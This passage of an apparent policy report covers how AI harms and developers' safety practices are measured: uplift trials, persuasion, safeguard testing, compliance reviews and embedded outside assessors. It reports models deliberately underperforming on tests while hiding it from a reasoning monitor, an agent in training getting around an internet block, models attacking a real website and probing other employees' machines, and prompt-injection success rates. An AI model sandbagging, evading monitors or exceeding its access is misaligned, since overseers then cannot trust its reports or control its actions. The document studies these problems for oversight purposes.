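Other fields have been somewhat quicker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by the UK institute, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a software pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

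Comparing people who use one model with people who use another avoids the refusals to work without AI that spoiled METR's developer productivity trial. An evaluator could repeat the comparison on the same task at each model release. Measuring the total effect of AI would still require a group without it.

### Beliefs, dependence and distress

Eight weeks is too short to show some effects. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Even a harm that affects one in 10,000 of them would affect at least 70,000 people.

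Beliefs can change during a single conversation, which makes persuasion fairly easy to study. A researcher asks people what they think, randomly assigns some of them to talk to an AI system about the subject, and asks again. In such experiments, AI-generated content has matched human writing at changing beliefs. For elections or public health, it matters more whether the change lasts and whether repeated conversations add to it.

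Suppose a weekly conversation shifts someone's opinion by two points on a 100-point scale. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each week, a regular user eventually moves ten points from where they started (2/0.2). If four-fifths fades, the shift levels off at 2.5 points (2/0.8). An experiment with one conversation would find a two-point shift in both cases. The value of the UK institute and Oxford University's 2026 persuasion experiments as evidence about lasting influence therefore depends on how long after the conversations researchers measured people's beliefs.

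Dependence takes longer to appear and is harder to define. Someone who always uses AI to write may have lost the ability to write, or may prefer to save time. A researcher could find out which by asking such people to do the same kind of writing without AI every six months. If their writing gets worse, and the writing of similar people who use AI less does not, they are probably losing the skill.

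For distress, the main difficulty is separating cause from effect. The loneliness seen in a small share of AI companion users may have come first, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, a survey could find that heavy users were about three times as likely to be lonely as other people. For example, suppose ten people in a group of 100 are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use chatbots heavily, three of the 12 heavy users are lonely (25%), compared with seven of the other 88 people (8%).

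Following people over time helps, because the researcher can see whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. A randomised experiment is better. Assigning people to heavy use would be wrong, but a researcher could offer a random half of existing heavy users a tool that limits their time, or a version of the chatbot that is less like a friend. Many would ignore the offer. If one in five changes their behaviour, the average effect is a fifth of the effect on those who change, and the experiment needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone changed.

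Most experiments are too small to show whether chatbot use affects rare crises. If one person in 1,000 has a severe mental health crisis in a year, and heavy use doubles that risk, the same formula gives about 23,500 people in each group. A more practical study would start with people who have sought emergency care and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. This would need hundreds of patients instead of tens of thousands of users, but it would depend on accurate records of what participants did with the chatbot, which usually only the participants and the developer have.

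Some of these effects cannot have been measured yet. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no study can have followed its users for much more than four years. Nobody can yet know how using a chatbot from primary school onwards affects an adult's ability to write, concentrate or make friends. Shorter studies, over months or a few years, are possible, and psychologists and public-health researchers may have published some where an AI evaluator would not think to look. A funder should commission a search of that literature before grading any of these gaps.

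### Studies that keep pace with new models

The slowest parts of a trial are recruiting people, getting ethical approval and training staff, and a permanent organisation could do much of this once instead of starting again for every study.

For biology, the trial author writing for METR suggests running a large trial every six months, or a continuous one that recruits as new models come out. Suppose a laboratory enrols 36 novices a month and randomly gives half of them the newest model. If the course lasts eight weeks, about 72 people would be taking part at any time, roughly half as many as Active Site had. After four months, each group would have 72 people, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. After two years, each would have 432, enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but only as an average over all the models released in that time.

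The laboratory should keep enrolling new comparison groups without AI for as long as the studies run. Reusing an old group would halve the number of new participants needed, but the internet changes along with the AI systems. As search engines and websites fill up with AI-written answers, an internet-only group gets more help from AI, even if staff carefully block chatbots. Even in 2025, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools.

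Trials run every six months would also come too late for some decisions. The METR post proposes them only for releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. A company can't do this once it has published a model for anyone to download, so it needs the evidence before release.

Measuring slow effects requires a standing panel, a large group of people who agree to take part in research for several years. A useful panel would include light users and people who don't use AI, and researchers would measure everyone's loneliness, beliefs and unaided skills at the start. Members would answer a survey every three months and, if they agreed, share records of their chatbot use. Whenever a developer released a new model or changed how its chatbot talks to people, researchers would already have measurements from before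 the change.

People leave panels, however. If 10% drop out every quarter, a panel of 10,000 has about 2,800 of its original members after three years. Detecting a small difference between two equal groups on a loneliness questionnaire, a tenth of a standard deviation, takes about 3,100 people in total, so the panel would be slightly too small by then. New recruits can restore its size, but they can't show how three years of use affects someone. Distressed people may also be the most likely to stop answering, which would make chatbots look safer than they are. Paying people to stay, and contacting a sample of those who leave, would reduce both problems.

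An ethics committee could approve one protocol for a whole series of studies. The protocol would fix the tasks, the safety rules, the consent form and the conditions for stopping, and leave the model's name blank. Researchers would need a new review only if early tests showed that a new model was more dangerous than the protocol allowed for. Platform trials in medicine are a precedent, since they add new drugs to a trial already running. For biology, the protocol should also specify who decides what is safe to publish. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts for this.

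Developers would have to provide access by the day of release. Researchers can give panel members a public chatbot without the developer's permission, but a biology trial needs a helpful-only version. Researchers also need notice of updates and the option to keep using an old version until a group has finished.

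## Whether safeguards work and companies keep their own rules

The novices in Active Site's trial used unfiltered models. The public gets the filtered versions, so a company deciding on a release also needs to know how much the filters reduce the danger. It has to test the same model with and without its safeguards. Otherwise, a low score on a dangerous task could mean either that the safeguards work or that the model lacks the ability. The difference matters because safeguards can fail, thieves can copy a model, and the next model will probably be more capable.

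### Both sides of a safeguard

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research non-profit FAR.AI, that developers should publish safety test results both with and without safeguards. They found that few did. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards, and Google only results with them. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

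Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safeguards. Then they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
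| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Testing both chemistry ability and compliance reveals differences between models that one test alone would miss. GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry scores. O1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got around its safeguards. These models are now outdated, and answering chemistry questions is a long way from making a weapon, but the reason for using both tests still holds.

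By 2026 OpenAI was publishing more of these comparisons. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested a policy that tells an agent when to stop and ask the user for approval, using simulated office work designed to tempt agents into mistakes:

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

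The same safeguard removed more than half of Sol's failures but few of Astra's, perhaps because Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires during training. A company could therefore be badly wrong if it assumed that a safeguard would help a new model as much as it helped the old one.

OpenAI has only a rough estimate of Astra's practical biology knowledge. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it declined to answer many questions fully, and counting all of those as correct raises its score to 90%. Its real ability is somewhere between the two scores, so the test doesn't establish whether it knows more than the experts. Testing a helpful-only version would narrow this range.

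Even then, the score would be too low if the model held back. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. A model may also hold back without being told to. OpenAI's biology tests of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. TheZvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them, though differences between the tests could also explain the results.

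Outside testers, too, often test a model only with or only without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that these tests did not use OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do this. Evidence about the product with safeguards comes mostly from the company. OpenAI believes, based on tests after the attack on Hugging Face, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented it.

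Testing each safeguard separately isn't enough either. On requests for biology help that could serve good or bad purposes, Astra responded safely 97% of the time. Suppose a separate filter blocks 90% of the unsafe responses that remain:

- If the model and the filter fail on unrelated requests, 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3%, get through.
- If the requests that fool the model also fool the filter, up to 3% get through.

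OpenAI trains the two separately to reduce this overlap, but an evaluator has to test them together to know how much overlap remains. SecureBio did this for biology. Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

### Safeguards in the live product

Most outside tests take place over a few days around a release. The developer may later change the model, its filters or the rules for who gets which version. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was at first easier to prompt into breaking its rules than OpenAI wanted, and the company adjusted which requests the model refuses. Someone relying on September's test of GPT-6 Astra would not have known about the weakness or the adjustment.

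OpenAI has partly filled this gap itself. It publishes results on its Safety Evaluations Hub "on an ongoing basis", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. System cards, by contrast, describe a model at launch. The hub's results are still OpenAI's own, and they measure performance on chosen test prompts rather than how often the models fail in ordinary use.

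A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. OpenAI monitors Astra's customers for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions, but not on every interface. On some interfaces, it can send an alert but can't pause the agent. If a monitor catches 90% of serious acts but can stop the agent in only 80% of the traffic, it can stop at most 72% of serious acts.

The speed of the response to an alert also matters. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A test of the monitor alone would count this as a success despite the delay after the alert.

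Outsiders also rarely test live safeguards in many languages. In Gaikwad's experiment, a small model failed only on translated requests, but it ran without a company's filters.

Long sessions give safeguards more chances to fail. Gray Swan tested Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working. On average, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 0.6%, and at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The true figure for 200 attempts is probably lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, but only a longer test would show how much lower.

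Monitoring can also get worse in longer sessions. The UK institute wanted to monitor Astra through the summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI provides, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

An outsider could measure these changes by sending the live product a private set of test requests every month. Detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10% takes about 430 requests a month, by the formula for uplift trials, or 4,300 to cover each combination of five languages and two session lengths. Programs could send the requests and do most of the grading. The requests should be harmless, so that failures do no damage, and the company would have to agree to treat them as forbidden. It would also have to agree not to ban the test accounts, while keeping its filters from recognising them.

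Harm that moves to another model is harder to measure. Suppose a safeguard blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, each from a different user. If 60% of the blocked users try a competitor's model and it helps half of them, 270 get help elsewhere, so the safeguard has prevented 630 cases rather than 900. An evaluator could send the blocked requests to other public models to find the maximum number that could succeed there, but would need a study with people to learn how many users actually switch.

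Some companies need this number to apply their own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that these companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

### How a compliance review would run

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptable. In it, the developer typically promises tests before release, sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger precautions, and lists security measures. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. A compliance review checks whether a company keeps these promises. Homewood and colleagues use "adequacy" for the separate question of whether the promises are strong enough.

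OpenAI made several checkable statements about how it handled Astra internally. Staff could not use the model until it had passed tests of its alignment (whether it acts as intended), monitoring covered all work in which it used tools, and the company paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements. A reviewer could check such promises like this:

1. *Fix the rules.* Collect every version of the framework, with the dates it applied, and turn each promise into something observable.
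2. *List the decisions.* Build the list from computer logs as well as the safety team's files, because a release that skipped the process may have left no file.
3. *Draw a sample.* Examine every major release and a random selection of smaller decisions from the whole year, since staff may be more careful just before a scheduled review.
4. *Compare each decision with the rule.* For Astra, check whether the test results came before the first internal use, and match records of the model's work with the monitor's records.
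5. *Interview staff in private.* Include people who objected to a decision. Employees may hold back because they fear their managers, a loss of pay or a breach of confidentiality, so the company should tell them in writing what they may say.
6. *Grade each case* as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or impossible to determine. Record how serious each departure was and who approved it.

Finding no breaches in a sample does not prove that every decision followed the rules. If three of 60 smaller decisions broke a rule, a random sample of 30 would miss all three with probability (30 × 29 × 28)/(60 × 59 × 58), or about 12%. If only one decision broke a rule, the sample would miss it half the time.

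The company should also decide beforehand which findings would delay a release. Otherwise it will decide after it knows the results, when it may already be ready to launch.

### What outsiders have reviewed so far

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security, and Anthropic was certified to an international information security standard, but security audits cover only part of a safety framework. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a compliance review because they covered one of the company's own thresholds. However, METR has not published a check of whether a sample of past decisions followed the company's rules.

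A search up to early December 2026 found no such review of any developer, so the provisional grade is "never made".

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work accurately. This suggests that an internal rule worked. But outsiders don't know exactly where the bar was, whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results, or whether earlier models would have passed. A review could check these things.

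Public scorecards can't answer those questions. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, and reports the average of seven experts' grades. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, and the other five companies received grades between D and F.

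These grades don't measure how well companies keep their own rules. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, while xAI had published one and got a D, only slightly higher. The institute says Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

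Scorecards are much better for detecting changes to the rules. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they came close to a danger threshold, in some cases by making the promise depend on competitors. A company that loosens a rule and then follows it would pass a compliance review, so someone still has to compare each version of the rules with the last.

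### The developers' objections and financial audit

Security is a serious objection to outside review, because a reviewer could leak information or be targeted by thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year, but we can't calculate the risk per review without knowing how many outsiders had access. A stolen model could also do far more harm to the public than leaked financial accounts.

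But a compliance reviewer rarely needs access to the model. Homewood and colleagues rate most process documents and internal reports as low in confidentiality, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and system logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as high. A reviewer can check the logs on the company's computers while the company records which files the reviewer opens.

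Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. Financial auditors routinely read contracts, prices and unpublished results. In 2017, every company in the S&P 500 share index used one of the four largest accounting firms, and most shared an auditor with a competitor. These firms know little about advanced AI, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that an AI company hire both an accounting firm and an AI evaluator.

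Reviewers can apply the version of a developer's framework that was in force during the period they are checking, as auditors do with accounting rules. This would answer developers who object that their frameworks are still changing. Vague wording is a bigger problem. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions, a promise it could not break whether or not it sought that input. Reviewers should list such promises as untestable instead of counting them as kept.

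Financial audit is a less reassuring precedent. Unlike AI developers, who write their own frameworks, companies follow accounting rules set by others, and many countries legally require large companies to have an audit. A developer can choose an easy year for a voluntary review, or never repeat it. Auditors also have a reason to please the clients who pay them, so the reviewer shouldn't sell the developer other services.

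The cost looks manageable for a large developer. Checking 40 decisions at 12 hours each and holding 25 interviews at four hours each, including preparation, would take 580 hours. At an assumed $400 an hour, the work would cost $232,000, plus the time of the company's staff and lawyers. A small developer could check fewer decisions, but some costs would stay the same.

Secrecy limits what a company can publish, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Homewood and colleagues' middle option for a first review is to publish the overall result and give a summary to governments and major customers. The public would learn little from the word "compliant" alone, so a funder or legislator could also ask for the number of decisions in the sample, how many got each grade, which promises the reviewer couldn't test, and which version of the framework applied. None of these details would help a thief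 or a competitor much.

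## Which organisations could make the missing measurements

A compliance review requires a company's private records, and a study of loneliness among chatbot users requires thousands of volunteers and several years. No single kind of organisation is well placed to do both. The table compares five kinds in general terms, though individual organisations differ.

| | Developers | Non-profit evaluators | Commercial evaluators and auditors | Government institutes | Universities |
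|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the contract allows | By agreement in the UK and US; the EU can demand it | Mostly public models |
| Independence | None | Often take no fees, but need developers' goodwill | Weak if the company under test pays | No company money, but governments have their own priorities | High, unless developers fund the work |
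| Skilled staff | The most | Very few | Can grow quickly; knowledge of advanced AI varies | Some, including security specialists | Strong on experiments with people |
| Legal powers | None over other companies | None | None | Strong in the EU, none over developers in the UK and US | None |
| Freedom to publish | Complete, including freedom to leave things out | Depends on the agreement | The client often decides | Broad, except for security secrets | High |
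| Speed | Days | Days to months | Weeks to months | Days to months | Months to years |

### Developers

Developers can test a model months before outsiders see it, and they have records of how their own staff use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then replayed a small set of the situations with better monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. No outsider could have done this as quickly, because only OpenAI had both the model and the records.

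The same episode shows the weakness of relying on developers. OpenAI's first tests failed to find these problems, and OpenAI then chose which situations to replay and how to grade the results. It rated everything the new monitoring missed as low severity. In one of those cases, according to OpenAI, the model explored other live machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated that case as more severe.

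Competitors can partly serve as outside reviewers. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them, although two companies that test each other may both soften their criticism. The tests covered only publicly released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published its results.

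### Non-profit evaluators

Non-profits' access to AI developers' systems has grown, as METR's work shows. In 2023, its predecessor at the Alignment Research Center examined GPT-4 before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre as saying that it would need to test the final version and do its own further training of the model before it could judge the dangers reliably. By 2026, METR had run test attacks on the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

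Staff are now harder to find than funding. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite having the funds.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have ties to the companies it evaluates. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. NPR reports that METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Disclosure lets readers allow for these ties, but they are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard,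 told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers.

METR has also had security failures. In 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, a developer that gives secrets to several small evaluators depends on the least secure one. Anyone who funds tests should therefore expect to pay for security too.

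### Commercial evaluators and auditors

Commercial firms can hire faster. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Such firms can also do routine testing for many clients. In early 2025, Scale AI and the US institute agreed to develop tests that developers could run through Scale. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own testing facilities. But developers could choose whether to run the tests and whether to share the results with the institute, so officials might have seen mainly good results.

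Faculty's work at Anthropic has the usual conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for it directly and also has a business relationship with Faculty's parent, Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Accenture could lose both the evaluation work and sales if Faculty's report is harsh. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation partnership didn't mention this conflict. They should have, although the conflict doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be wrong.

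Outside suppliers can also make dangerous technical mistakes. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. If one supplier builds tests for many developers, the same mistake can recur at each of them, so someone other than the builder should check the network before a hacking test starts.

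### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot force a developer to hand over a model, and its time with a model depends on the developer. This access has still been enough to produce some of the best public evidence. In September 2026, the institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated software suppliers. It has also reported on persuasion and on novices doing laboratory work.

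The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

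At first, CAISI thought these flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Evaluators with only a few days often have to stop after the first analysis, which in this case would have given OpenAI false reassurance.

CAISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. An institute without legal powers needs the developer's consent to test a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

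The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model. The Office can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if the Office suspects a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. It is less clear how far these powers reach when a company uses a model only internally and has not put it on the EU market.

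The office's best-known publications so far are rules and guidance, especially the Code of Practice. A search up to early December 2026 found no evaluation of a named model that the office had published, though it may have run some confidentially. An adviser in an EU country could ask the office which models it has tested and what it plans to disclose.

Courts and prosecutors can also compel evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may bring out records that no voluntary evaluator could get. But it could take years, and lawyers look for evidence that helps their case, so what they find is a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen.

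### Universities

University researchers can usually publish what they find, and they have long experience of running experiments with people, such as the University of Oxford's persuasion experiments with the UK institute, and of getting the ethical approval these require. But they rarely have access to unreleased models, and academic publication is slow compared with the pace of new releases.

University researchers can also make avoidable mistakes. For example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used one of the AI systems they were testing to judge the results. Another problem is that few of the university papers surveyed by Strauss and colleagues dealt with high-risk areas of use.

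Work on public documents needs no access, so universities could do much more of it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. This method is limited because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise when a company revises its policy without explaining the changes.

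### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR staff began work inside Anthropic in October 2026, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The team can study the company's risks, incidents and practices. Studying the practices would let METR check whether Anthropic follows its own rules.

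Anthropic says it cannot veto the findings and can only require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Reuters quotes METR as saying its report will openly describe its scope, access and other limitations. Reuters gives no end date for the arrangement.

These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and transparency about redactions.

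The new redaction terms are much better for readers than those of METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which METR says let the company redact any non-public information. That study began earlier under a separate agreement, so it doesn't show how the new terms work in practice. A good test will be whether METR can still publish the evidence behind its main conclusions under the "narrow" redactions. Details of model architecture are off limits, for example, and a company could interpret that category broadly.

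Some critics doubt that six people are enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside large banks. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that banks get whole teams of examiners and procedures developed over decades, while six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up.

Krell is right about the volume. If all six spent 30 hours a week reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would read about 54,000 in a 50-week year. Anthropic's search for internet incidents covered 481 million, nearly 9,000 times as many. The team can still learn a lot from random samples and from testing the company's monitors, but it can't promise that nothing serious happened in the transcripts it didn't read.

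### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire is a research company that analyses what happens inside AI models. The terms below come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted by Zvi and ITPro, and from press reports.

| Assessor | Scope | Length and team | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | Two reports |
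| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; team size not reported | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | Lessons during the project; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

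OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, and can talk to staff. They can publish after the company has redacted confidential information.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing the third claim comes close to making the missing count of misbehaviour in real use. Apollo's report will be far more useful if it includes how many runs Apollo examined and how many incidents its method would have missed.

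OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI has chosen the training run for METR, which can set its own priorities within it. According to a footnote in the announcement, this is less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

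These terms improve on the summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that their researchers worked under escort and that their company devices never left the premises. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards.

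### The gap between the pledge and the terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Critics say the November terms fall well short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell an assessor what it has missed.

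Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the article's criticism.

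Zvi raises a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is largely right. The closest is Transluce's planned second assessment, which is supposed to include information on how test results affect release decisions. But so far the companies have only said they intend to do this, and a compliance review would also need a complete list of decisions to sample from.

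Explaining its approach, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurances at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing. OpenAI also says its protocols balance access against security and confidentiality. Companies fear that outsiders working on their premises could take secrets to rivals.

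That fear is a good reason to withhold trade secrets that an assessor doesn't need to answer its question. It is a weaker reason to restrict conversations, because Anthropic faces the same risk and encourages its staff to talk to METR. Narrow questions have one advantage, which is that six people are more likely to assess four precise claims well than a whole company. But an assessor that can't look beyond the agreed questions may never find out that a different question mattered more.

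The four projects don't fulfil Altman's pledge, but they can still produce useful measurements. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, calls them a reasonable first step.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

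Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two explanations for the dismissals could both be true, because sending a document to an evaluator can break a confidentiality policy. To judge whether the firings were fair, someone would need to see what the three employees shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public.

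The dismissals could damage measurement even if OpenAI was right. Suppose one employee in ten knows of a serious problem, and an assessor interviews 20 employees at random. If half of those who know would mention it, the assessor has a 64% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.95²⁰). If fear cuts that share from half to a tenth, the chance falls to 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Assessors should therefore ask for written protection for employees who speak to them, and report whether the interviews were private.

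### What shared bodies could standardise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. If one evaluator refuses poor terms, a developer can look for another that will accept them. Evaluators could strengthen their position by jointly setting minimum terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has made a start with AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A separate standard called STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their own tests were rigorous, so far only for chemical and biological weapons. The forum could add rules for embedded work, including:

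- notice of at least 20 business days before a release, instead of the 10 to 14 days that Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says evaluators often get;
- private interviews with employees whom the assessor chooses;
- a standard list of redactions that shows which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, like the table in METR's study at Anthropic;
- a statement of who paid, what other business the parties do together, and who could block publication.

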